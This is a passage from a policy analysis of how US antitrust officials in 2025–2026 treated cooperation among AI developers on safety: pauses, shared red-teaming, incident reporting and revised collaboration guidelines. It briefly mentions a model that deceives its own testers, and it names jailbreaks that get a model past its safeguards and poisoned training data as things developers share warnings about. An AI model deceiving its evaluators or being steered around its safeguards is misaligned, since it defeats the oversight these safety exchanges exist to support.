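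The worry about changing markets is stronger for AI. An exemption that Congress wrote around one year's leading developers could easily protect the wrong companies two years later. The copying problem is realistic too, since developers with permission to pause after a failed safety test might start to coordinate launch dates in general. But the airline case also supports a milder conclusion than Kallay's, which is that exemptions should be conditional and reviewed often. Delta and Aeromexico's immunity came with conditions, and an agency could revoke it and did, so the case is only a weak reason to have no exemptions.

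In July 2025 the European Commission sent the car industry a comfort letter, a written indication that it did not object to the industry's plan to negotiate licences as a group. Kallay said that such groups are illegal buyers' cartels under American law. A similar letter to an AI company would probably carry little weight with American enforcers.

### Holyoak and Meador

Holyoak was the most relaxed of the four. In *Antitrust and AI* (Holyoak 2025), a speech to an AI conference on 3 June, she called the field "a competition enthusiast's paradise", though she expected it to consolidate. She gave the views as her own. She also said the government would not be able to shield American companies from "the bright, unflattering light of international competition", in effect rejecting the creation of national champions.

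Unlike Slater, she treated national security as a real concern that competition policy does not cover. She imagined a hostile state subsidising an AI company so that it could sell below cost. Consumers would gain from the low prices but might lose control of their personal data, and she thought the whole federal government should look carefully at such a case. She did not extend this reasoning to safety, but it would naturally make safety a problem for other parts of government too, which would not help companies that want to solve it by agreeing among themselves.

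She also remarked in passing that enforcers have plenty of experience with two companies that merge or agree to reduce output. Her point was that AI raises harder questions, such as which products it competes with. But the remark is relevant to the defence that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them per se. An enforcer who shares Holyoak's view could reply that a pause is a kind of agreement enforcers already know, even if they don't know the industry well.

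Meador spoke three times in early 2026. In *Keynote Address*, delivered in Palo Alto on 15 January, Meador (2026) said that as a Senate aide in the Biden years he got calls from businesses that were trying to obey the law but couldn't tell what the FTC wanted. He said it is abusive to make enforcement "a guessing game" for political ends. His examples were about mergers, but an AI company could fairly cite his remarks to him when asking which test results it may share.

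On 19 March, in *America First Antitrust*, Meador (2026) said more about pretext than any of the others. He said that under the previous administration companies had used social goals such as diversity and environmental policy as "cover" for turning regulators against their competitors. To detect a false reason, he said, enforcers should look first at internal documents, testimony from others in the market and complaints from trading partners. His example was Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, which had tried to buy the only two companies with active clinical trials of a new treatment and argued that the purchases would save lives. Meador contrasted this argument with the company's strategy documents, in which it called one of the two a "competitive threat".

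This approach to safety claims is better than general suspicion because it can clear a company as well as implicate it. If four developers agreed to delay their models, their emails would probably show whether staff were worried about the models' safety or about competitors' launch dates.

Four days later, in *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, Meador (2026) complained that companies use innovation as a "vague, all-purpose defense". He would give it weight only where evidence shows that the challenged conduct itself produces the innovation. The same test would suit safety, though he did not say so. Under that test, a developer would have to show that the agreement itself makes models safer, and its good safety record elsewhere would not count.

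Meador also warned that deceptive practices can start a "race to the bottom", in which companies weaken quality, protections or transparency to stay competitive. His use of the phrase is closer to Felstead's than to Khan's, since the pressure he describes comes from competition itself. He proposed that the FTC use its consumer protection powers alongside its competition powers, and did not suggest that the companies agree to stop racing.

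### The truck makers' agreement

Meador called the Clean Truck Partnership a "textbook" case of misused government power. His criticism is the closest thing in this period to an official view of a slowdown agreement. In July 2023, four manufacturers with about 99 percent of the American heavy-duty truck market signed the partnership agreement with the California Air Resources Board. They promised to follow the state's emissions rules, with some modifications, even if a court ruled that the board lacked authority to impose them. The agreement capped sales of certain trucks.

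The FTC investigated the Clean Truck Partnership and closed the case in August 2025 after the manufacturers promised not to enforce the agreement against each other or sign another like it with a state. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025), the commission wrote that antitrust law takes "the dimmest possible view of agreements among competitors to restrict output". The commission did not weigh cleaner air against fewer trucks, although the statement was a natural place to say so if a public purpose could soften its view of such an agreement.

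California's involvement did not reassure the commission either. A state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts the policy as its own and supervises it. The commission doubted that this shield covered the truck makers, for three reasons:

- All of them had signed a single document, so one company might try to enforce it against another.
- Their promises were to survive even if the state lost its legal authority.
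- California's voters and legislature had no obvious way to change the terms.

AI developers who hoped to pause under an agreement with a friendly state government would face the same objections. The first objection would be the most serious, because a pause needs some means of enforcement.

This carries more weight than a speech because it comes from the commission itself, but it is not a ruling. The commission expressly left open whether anyone had broken the law, and no court tested its reasoning. The administration was also fighting California's emissions rules at the time, so dislike of the policy may explain some of the severity. The commission might have responded more mildly to a safety agreement that the White House favoured.

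### Does the argument carry over to safety?

Neither Slater nor the other three applied the reply about national champions to safety, so what follows is analysis of where their reasoning leads.

Some of this applies easily to safety. A company that wants leniency because AI is dangerous and one that wants it because AI is vital to defence are both saying that the industry is too important for the ordinary rules, an argument antitrust law does not recognise. Slater's objection that this argument has no limit would also defeat a general claim that AI is too dangerous for competition. But it does not rule out a request to run joint tests, share information or pool resources, the kinds of coordination Felstead has in mind, because the request covers only specified conduct and the companies would remain subject to the law in everything else.

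The larger difference is in what the companies want. A would-be national champion wants to build more, sooner, and says that enforcement will hold it back. Slater could answer that competition will produce more technology, faster. But a company that cites safety may want to produce less. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace, and that the FTC's chairman was suspicious of the pitch. Telling such a company that competition speeds up innovation repeats its own complaint. The history of AT&T and Microsoft doesn't answer that complaint, because nobody in those cases claimed that the new products would arrive too fast.

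So Slater's best argument loses much of its force, but the companies' legal position gets worse. The law allows a company to dominate a market by making better products, but it treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as about the worst thing they can do. Slater also said at Georgetown that central planning fails whether it happens in "a party headquarters or a corporate campus", and developers who jointly decide how fast their field should move are planning in that sense. In *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, her first formal address as head of the Division, in April 2025, she quoted Adam Smith's remark that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public. She would very probably have opposed a slowdown agreement, but it is much harder to tell whether she would have objected to an exchange of red-teaming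 results.

Slater said at Georgetown, "As long as there are powerful monopolists, there will be fearmongering." She was referring to AT&T's warning about the Cold War, and the line is easy to misapply to AI safety. A developer who warns that its own product is dangerous is making a different claim, which could drive customers away.

### What changed from Khan and Kanter

Officials' position on exemptions changed very little. Kanter had said that the same principles apply whether an innovation runs on steam, transistors or machine learning, and Slater would have agreed. She used two of Khan's examples, the 1956 settlement with AT&T and the Microsoft case. Kallay went further than Khan, who had only described the law, by arguing that exemptions in general are bad policy.

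These officials differed about regulation. Khan had called for it in the title of her op-ed. Slater thought early rules would protect the companies Khan worried about. Holyoak said enforcers are reluctant to make rules in advance, and Meador rejected both heavy regulation and automatic deference to large companies.

This disagreement matters more for safety than the agreement about exemptions, because developers who cannot agree on a pause without antitrust risk can still ask for a law that orders one. While Khan was in office, a developer could at least hope that her colleagues in government would favour such rules. Slater distrusted both private agreements and early public rules, which would leave each developer to decide alone how careful to be while competing with the others.

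Slater objected to premature regulation, but she did not claim that the decision whether to regulate was hers. She said in her first address that antitrust agencies should enforce the laws that Congress passed, "not the laws they wish Congress had passed". By that principle, she would have had to respect an exemption for safety work if Congress had enacted one.

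## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Slater offered her Fordham speech as support for the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published on 23 July 2025. The plan contains no antitrust exemption or safe harbour, for safety work or anything else. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's recommendations. The word "antitrust" does not appear in the recommendations, and "competition" refers to competition between countries.

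In the plan, the White House told the FTC to drop cases that get in the way of AI innovation and proposed a government-led centre for sharing warnings about security threats. A developer might infer that enforcers would leave individual companies alone more often, and that the government wanted rivals to talk to each other about security. Both inferences are reasonable, but neither extends to an agreement between companies to slow down AI development.

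Only Congress can grant an antitrust exemption, but the White House could have asked the FTC and the Antitrust Division to explain how existing law treats joint safety work, as they did in 2014 for sharing information about cyber threats. The White House didn't request this in the plan, though it did request guidance on other subjects. For example, the Treasury was to clarify the tax treatment of AI training for workers, and the Justice Department was to advise agencies on deepfakes as evidence. Anthropic had already asked the government for guidance on safety coordination. The omission doesn't show whether developers repeated that request in their comments on the plan, and it may mean only that nobody drafting the plan thought of antitrust as an AI problem. The FTC and the Antitrust Division took up guidance on collaboration in a separate inquiry in 2026.

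### The review of FTC cases

The instruction to the FTC appears under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". It calls for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to make sure that none relies on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC is also to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and try to change or cancel any with the same effect. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put their number at more than a dozen.

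The instruction covers both consumer protection and competition cases. Axios reported in August 2025 that it had unsettled the agency's work on AI and competition. It is hard to say how much of that work was at risk because, as White & Case's *Eyes on AI* notes, the administration did not identify the theories it objected to.

Some of the work had Republican support. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, FTC staff published a study of the deals that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had made with Anthropic and OpenAI. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, and Holyoak voted to approve it, though they objected to a section that speculated about future harm. They wrote that the FTC must not "charge headlong to regulate AI" but should remain "a vigilant competition watchman" against big companies that might control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.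 The agency's new leaders therefore wanted restraint before the White House asked for it, though more in regulation than in antitrust.

The first case that the FTC reopened under the plan was about consumer deception, not competition. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that can draft customer reviews, of giving people the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on any service that generates reviews. The FTC cancelled the settlement on 22 December 2025. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), it is uncommon for the agency to do this unless the company has petitioned for it.

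The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* reasoned that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had used a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr had reason to know of one. Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and paper. The commissioners concluded that because Rytr had broken no law, the ban protected nobody and only burdened innovation.

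This reasoning is narrower than the plan's wording. The commissioners found the burden undue because the ban was not based on any violation. A developer that had made an unlawful agreement with its rivals could not make that argument, so the Rytr decision would be of little help to it.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) surveys the agency's work up to August 2026. The only reversal it describes is the cancelled Rytr order, which concerned fake reviews and was the only visible result of the FTC's review after a year. The other cases it covers concern companies that allegedly made false claims about AI products. They include a proposed $18 million judgment against Air AI, over promises about what its customers would earn, and an order against Workado, over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC may also have dropped competition investigations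 that it never announced, since it usually keeps investigations confidential.

### Sharing security threats

Operators in industries such as water, finance and healthcare use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to warn each other about attacks. The White House proposed one for AI, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats such as autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, and to brief the government.

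This would help with some kinds of safety cooperation. If a developer discovers that outsiders can trick its model into leaking private data, that is a security threat, and its rivals would benefit from a warning. A report that a model deceives its own testers would be harder to classify as a security threat.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He added that the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

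President Trump ordered the creation of a related body first. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members coordinate their searches for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched the Gold Eagle initiative that July, and Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) traces it to this order.

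The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the arrangement included developers of open-source models, though he did not name them, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Their inclusion lowers the antitrust risk somewhat, because smaller rivals have less reason to complain that the leading companies have shut them out.

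The June order has no antitrust provision, so companies still depend on other laws for protection. The main one, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is now due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Companies have also lost some reassurance. The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council where executives from critical industries could discuss incidents with officials and each other. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's liability protections gave them confidence that they could talk without antitrust exposure, and that the department left those protections out of the council's replacement. Health-ISAC is the healthcare industry's information-sharing centre, so it has an interest in restoring the protections. Still,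 its complaint suggests that a government invitation to share information does not satisfy company lawyers.

The administration seems to know about the problem. On 12 November 2026 the President's AI task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, EconoTimes reported, citing Reuters. Members also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Such standards would go further than the centre in the plan, because a safety incident need not involve an attacker. The task force adopted no rule and created no new legal protection. CISA, whose staff had been working on the centre, had no visible part in the task force, and experts told Geller that the group could stumble without it (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

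### Evaluation

The plan also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The risks include cyberattacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons. The plan recommends that CAISI hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers compare evaluation methods, and that the department convene a consortium to develop better ways of measuring AI.

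Government testing creates little antitrust risk, because each developer deals with CAISI, not with its rivals. A consortium brings rivals together, so any common safety test it produced would carry the usual risks of joint standard-setting. Having an official present might help keep the discussion on measurement.

In the June 2026 order, Trump went further and told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. If several developers did so, some releases might be delayed without any agreement between the companies. This resembles the shared-auditor version of a coordinated pause that Felstead graded, with the government as the auditor. The important difference is that a bad result does not oblige anyone to pause. The order also expressly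 does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

### Why a slowdown agreement gets no cover

A slowdown agreement itself burdens AI innovation. An enforcer who sued to stop one could argue that the lawsuit served the plan, which opens with a chapter on accelerating innovation. The companies would have trouble using the plan to argue that the FTC should let them slow innovation.

The plan's instruction to the FTC is too limited to protect AI companies that cooperate on safety. It requires the FTC to review old investigations and existing orders, but a new agreement would prompt a new investigation. It does not mention the Antitrust Division, and it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

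An agreement to pause also goes beyond sharing information about threats. Suppose a developer warns its rivals through a government clearinghouse that a training method produces models that help attackers. Each rival may decide on its own to delay its next model while it checks for the problem. If the rivals promise one another to delay, that is a separate agreement about output, and the oil companies' case from the 1930s shows how little official encouragement would help them.

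The plan recognises that a developer is free to decide alone to hold back a model. In a passage on open-source AI, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model "is fundamentally up to the developer". Section 1 does not cover such a decision by a single company.

Developers could fairly reply that the plan treats frontier models as a possible source of national security risks, and that a short joint pause to repair a serious flaw would reduce those risks. This argument might persuade officials not to bring a case, but it would be a weak defence in court for the same reason that the national security plea Slater rejected was weak.

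### The neighbouring orders and Baasch's remark

Three other executive actions from 2025 are often mentioned alongside the plan. None of them changed the rules on agreements between rivals, because a President cannot amend the Sherman Act by executive order.

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to report on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Such a requirement can serve safety without companies making agreements with each other. The early-access framework of June 2026 also works without such agreements, but it is voluntary.

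In August 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's order on competition. Axios called this perhaps the clearest break yet with Biden-era antitrust, and Senator Amy Klobuchar predicted higher prices and less innovation. Slater defended the decision as a move away from letting regulators "prescribe outcomes". But the repeal changed little, at least on special treatment for large companies. The rescinded order stated that the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization", and Slater made much the same argument about national champions in her own speeches that year.

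The December 2025 order on national AI policy targeted state laws. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) explains that the order did not change the FTC's statutory powers, but directed the agency to state how the ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI models. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement, which concerns consumer protection and which DiResta describes as a warning against secretly steering a model's answers away from what users expect. The order's opposition to state laws matters more for a slowdown, because a pause required by law is the only kind with no antitrust risk. The July 2025 plan had already recommended limiting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

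On 26 March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, told an antitrust event in Washington that in AI "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs", whose models overtook one another every week. The council advises the President on economic policy and does not enforce competition law.

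Baasch was talking about concentration, not cooperation, and his remark gives developers no reason to expect leniency for a joint pause. Frequent overtaking is good evidence that five companies are competing hard. But five companies are also few enough to make an agreement practical, and if they agreed to stop overtaking one another, Baasch would lose his reason for not worrying about concentration.

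## The US guidelines on collaboration: withdrawn in 2024, reconsidered in 2026

The White House's Action Plan did not ask for guidance on cooperation between AI companies, but the FTC and Justice Department had once offered general guidance on cooperation between competitors. Their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how officials would judge joint research, information sharing, joint purchasing and other joint projects. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after 24 years, and in February 2026 they asked the public what a replacement should cover. AI safety was not the reason for either step, but some of the replies discussed it.

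### What the guidelines offered

The agencies worried that companies would give up useful joint projects if they thought the law treated every agreement between rivals as suspect. They therefore set out the steps officials would follow in examining an agreement. Unless the agreement was illegal per se, officials would look at its purpose, the companies' market shares, how free each company remained to compete, how long the agreement would last and whether newcomers could enter the market. They would weigh the benefits only if harm looked likely.

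The passage on sharing information would have been the most useful to a developer with red-teaming results to share. The agencies considered current and future plans riskier to share than historical information, and one company's data riskier than aggregated data. They treated prices, costs and strategy as the most sensitive subjects. They also suggested safeguards, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research project. By these standards, a developer would take little risk in sharing an account of how testers broke a model already on sale, but considerable risk in sharing the testing schedule for an unreleased one.

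The guidelines would have been less help with a common safety test. According to a footnote, they do not cover the anticompetitive effects of standard-setting or the harm a collaboration does by shutting out other rivals. Those are the main antitrust risks when a few leading companies write a test together, so restoring the old text unchanged would not address them.

The guidelines also contained two safe harbours, which the agencies called safety zones. Under the general one, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if the participants and the collaboration itself together held no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. In the guidelines' example, two companies with 6 percent each and a joint venture with 3 percent have a total of 15 percent and are inside the zone. If a third company with 6 percent joins, the total is 21 percent and they are outside it.

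The agencies did not presume that companies outside a zone had broken the law, and they wrote that many projects outside the zones were good for competition. According to a Justice Department paper, the agencies could still challenge conduct inside a zone.

### Why the leading developers would have fallen outside

Suppose seven companies sell frontier models. A has 30 percent of the market, B has 25, C has 20, D has 10, E has 6, F has 5 and G has 4. A joint safety project sells nothing, so it adds no share of its own.

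| Who takes part | Combined share | Inside the 20 percent zone? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 85% | No |
| C and D | 30% | No |
| D and E | 16% | Yes |
| D, E and F | 21% | No |

No project that includes A, B or C can qualify, because A and B each exceed the limit on their own and C already reaches it. The zone was designed for small companies that team up against bigger ones, but safety cooperation is most valuable among the companies with the most capable models.

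The developers might argue for a wider market, such as all business software with AI features, where the four leaders might have 12, 10, 8 and 4 percent. Their combined share would be 34 percent, still over the limit. Even a combined share of 15 percent in the wider market would not help them if the project also affected the narrow one, because the limit applied to each affected market.

Under the second zone, for research, the agencies would not normally object to a project's effect on innovation, whatever the participants' market shares, if at least three independent research efforts that could serve as close substitutes remained outside it. If A and B evaluated each other's models, five other developers would remain outside. If A, B, C and D all joined, exactly three would remain, and the agencies would ask whether E, F and G had the money, staff and specialised assets to do comparable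 work, which in frontier AI they might well not have. The zone covered only harm to innovation, so officials could still examine the project's effect on sales of existing models.

Neither zone applied to agreements that are illegal per se, which probably rules out a slowdown agreement whatever the shares.

### The battery that nobody would sell

One of the guidelines' ten worked examples resembles an agreement to slow down. Three companies make most flashlight batteries, and each has a patent on a way to make one that lasts a hundred years. Each would profit from launching it first, but together they would earn less if all three sold it. The new battery needs a zinc part, so they agree to use only copper. The agencies wrote that they would probably challenge the agreement as per se illegal, because it is simply an agreement not to make the new product.

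Under the per se rule, it would not help AI developers to argue that they would be protecting the public while the battery makers were protecting profits, although that is a real moral difference. The agencies also listed "slowing the pace" of research among the harms that joint research agreements can cause. They thought harm more likely where only companies with special assets can do the research, which describes frontier AI fairly well.

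The developers' best chance under the guidelines would have been to attach the pause to real joint work. The agencies applied the rule of reason to a restriction if it was reasonably necessary to a project in which companies combined staff, technology or money to make something better. If four developers had pooled their researchers to repair a flaw that all their models shared, they could have argued that a promise not to release until the repair was ready belonged to the project. They would have had to explain why each developer could not decide to wait on its own. They could not have argued that racing is dangerous, because the agencies, citing the engineers' case, refused to consider any claim "that competition itself is unreasonable".

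### The withdrawal

On 11 December 2024, the FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines, with Khan in the majority and Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting. The Justice Department and FTC gave their reasons in a one-page statement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. They wrote that the courts had decided many important cases since 2000, that the guidelines relied on policy documents no longer in force, and that the guidelines risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". They also wrote that the guidelines failed to address new technologies, including AI and pricing algorithms.

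AI was therefore one of the stated reasons for the withdrawal, but safety was not. The agencies complained that the old guidelines did not cover AI's effects on competition. They did not replace the guidelines, and told companies to read the statutes and the cases.

The agencies' reasons support revising the guidelines more than withdrawing them. Some of the documents behind the guidelines had lapsed. But in *Alston*, the first case the agencies cited, the Supreme Court applied the same rule of reason and relied on the engineers' case much as the guidelines had. The agencies also conceded that parts of the guidelines might still be accurate, but did not say which.

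The agencies made an exception for their 2014 statement on cyber threats, which stayed in force. They repeated that properly designed sharing of information about such threats should not raise antitrust concerns. This matters for AI because a developer that warned rivals about an attack on its systems faced about the same antitrust risk after the vote as before.

How much the others lost is debatable. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq predicted that ending the safety zones would have little real effect. The 20 percent zone had already been useless to the largest AI developers, but they lost a possible argument under the research zone and an official account of which information is risky to share.

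### Two dissents, neither about AI

Ferguson (2024), in the one-paragraph *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the commission was acting "a mere 40 days" before a new president took office. He thought the agency should review its guidance from time to time, but the outgoing majority's time to do so was over. He did not defend the safety zones or argue that rivals should cooperate more.

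A month later, Ferguson (2025) made the same objection when the commission issued a policy statement on the antitrust exemption for workers' labour activity. He dissented because the statement came days before the inauguration, and wrote that the Biden commission "has no future". Within five weeks he had opposed withdrawing one piece of guidance and issuing another, so he was evidently objecting to the timing.

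Holyoak also complained about the timing. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) further objected that withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement "leaves businesses grasping in the dark", and added in a footnote that not every business has antitrust lawyers "on speed dial". This second objection is much closer to what AI companies have asked for, since they too say they don't know what the law allows. But it calls for clear rules, which need not be lenient. The agencies could have met her complaint in full by publishing a page stating that joint pauses are illegal.

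### The inquiry of February 2026

The agencies opened a joint public inquiry on 23 February 2026. By then Ferguson was FTC chairman and Omeed Assefi was acting head of the Antitrust Division. In the Justice Department announcement, the agencies asked which topics needed guidance, such as joint licensing, and which new technologies and business models needed it, such as algorithmic pricing, "information and data sharing" and labour collaborations. They also asked what legal, economic or technological developments they should take into account.

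The announcement does not mention AI or safety, but commenters could raise both in response to its questions about new technology and data sharing.

Assefi said that procompetitive collaborations are "not only permissible but also encouraged". But "procompetitive" already means good for competition, and nobody at either agency had claimed that such collaborations were unlawful. He did not address whether joint safety work counts as procompetitive, which AI companies need to know.

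Ferguson said the previous administration had withdrawn the guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses in the dark. He offered no evidence for that motive. The complaint about leaving businesses in the dark was Holyoak's, and Ferguson had not made it in 2024. His own agency had also left businesses without replacement guidelines for more than a year.

The agencies first set a deadline of 24 April for public comments, then extended it to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The law firm Williams Mullen expected new guidance to follow. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a Q&A with antitrust experts, described the agencies as still revising the guidelines. The agencies do not appear to have published even a draft by early December.

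### What commenters asked for on AI

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, wrote that new guidelines would fill a gap that had left businesses without meaningful certainty. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) proposed a revised research zone and a new safe harbour for early-stage projects. Three other comments discussed AI at more length.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) devoted almost all of its submission, *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, to cooperation on AI. It asked for a safe harbour covering both AI security and AI safety. It argued mainly that the government would have less reason to impose heavy regulation if companies could reduce risks together. It also argued that the 2014 statement is too narrow, because it concentrates on technical details such as attack signatures and internet addresses. AI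 developers also want to tell each other about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data.

CEI is right about that gap, and a jailbreak is similar enough to an ordinary software weakness for the 2014 reasoning to apply. But its proposal would also cover hallucinations, which are confidently worded false statements in a model's output. Customers choose between models partly by how often these occur. A safe harbour would have to distinguish between rivals sharing methods for reducing hallucinations, which may improve everyone's product, and rivals agreeing on how many are acceptable, which would mean they had stopped competing on quality.

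The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, made the most detailed proposal. Its *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* asks the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and add one of 25 percent for research, as in the EU. Participants who outgrew the limit would keep their protection for two years, so that they would not be penalised for a project's success. The paper argues that the worst damage from legal uncertainty goes unseen, because it consists of projects that companies never start.

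One of ICLE's examples is OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of each other's models. Citing Felstead, ICLE suggests that antitrust worries may have limited the companies to testing models already on the market. But ICLE's proposals would probably not have solved that problem, because the two companies together would very likely have more than 25 percent of any market for frontier models.

ICLE would also protect some data sharing regardless of market share, on four conditions:

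- An independent third party runs the arrangement.
- The companies share only aggregated or anonymised data.
- They leave out current prices, output and business plans.
- Other companies in the market can join on equal terms.

A pool of incident reports could meet these conditions. Two companies testing each other's unreleased models could not, since each has to know whose model it is testing. ICLE's separate protection for cyber-threat information might cover some of the results, but it asked for no safe harbour for AI safety as such. (Its recommendation on "safety standards" concerns workplaces.)

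Alden Abbott (2026), now at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, listed safety testing as one of four kinds of AI collaboration that the agencies should ordinarily leave alone. His *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* mentioned common testing methods, red-teaming protocols and shared categories for reporting incidents. He thought market shares are a poor guide to whether a project does harm, because AI markets change quickly. He would look instead at what the companies are doing together, an approach that would help the leading developers far more than any market-share threshold.

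He also gave a reason that the other two did not develop, which is that joint safeguards can prevent harm AI companies would otherwise impose on outsiders. This is the economic objection to the engineers' case, but a court would probably still refuse to count such a benefit. An agency has more freedom because it can decide not to spend its budget suing companies over joint safety tests.

Abbott also said that companies must not use safety as "a pretext for cartelization or exclusion", and that a bare agreement on output would lose all protection. It is hard to describe a slowdown agreement as anything other than a bare agreement on output.

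### The case against looser rules

All these commenters wanted more room for collaboration. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya had made the opposing case when he voted for the withdrawal. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), he wrote that collaborations among competitors "carry significant risks" of conduct that harms consumers, and that the safe harbours had no basis in law. He thought the FTC would be failing in its duty if it left in place flawed guidance that businesses "could mistakenly rely upon".

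ICLE answered that a safe harbour is only a statement of enforcement policy, which the law neither requires nor forbids, and that agencies with limited staff should not spend time on projects unlikely to do harm. This answers the complaint about legal basis but not the point about reliance, because customers and state attorneys general can still sue over a project that the federal agencies have promised not to challenge. The agencies could reduce that danger by stating prominently in any new guidelines that such lawsuits remain possible.

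Bedoya looked forward to the new administration issuing guidance. He was writing about collaboration in general, but CEI's own comment includes a worry specific to AI. It discusses Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses, so that they could repair their systems. CEI cites Madhavi Singh's warning in ProMarket that the coalition "risks violating Section 1", and treats it as evidence that companies need a safe harbour. The warning could equally be a reason to write a safe harbour carefully, since whoever runs a project like this decides which companies see a powerful model first.

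Even ICLE opposed one safe harbour, for groups of companies that negotiate patent licences together. It distinguished these groups, whose members would otherwise bargain separately and compete, from patent pools, which combine technologies that work together. The same distinction is useful for AI, where developers who combine different kinds of testing expertise resemble a patent pool, while those who agree when to release competing models resemble a negotiating group.

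### How much the inquiry signals

The inquiry is good evidence that the agencies want to give companies clearer rules, but weak evidence that they want to let AI companies do more together. Assefi and Ferguson presented it as correcting a predecessor's mistake, and said the new guidance would build on the 2000 guidelines, including their battery example. Seven months later, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He can hold that view and still favour new guidelines, because guidelines don't exempt companies from antitrust law.

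The most likely benefit for AI companies is a clear statement about sharing test results and incident reports, though the agencies may prefer to stay general. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, saw the inquiry as a chance to address AI but warned against being too prescriptive. General guidelines would leave developers to work out for themselves what they can share, so a worked example about red-teaming would help them more than another sentence praising collaboration.

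In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One of its two suggested answers was that no exemption is needed, because existing legal principles are enough to identify genuine safety cooperation. A developer that cannot wait for new guidelines can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter on its project.

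## Omeed Assefi in April 2026: sharing information against copying by Chinese firms

On 6 April 2026, while the agencies were collecting comments on new guidelines, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Ten days later an interviewer asked Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Antitrust Division, about the arrangement. He left AI companies more room to cooperate than Slater's speeches had, but he did not say whether the sharing was legal.

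### What the companies shared

The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer asks a powerful "teacher" model many questions and trains its own "student" model on the answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making a version of one's own model that is smaller and cheaper to run. US developers call it adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale and against their terms of service.

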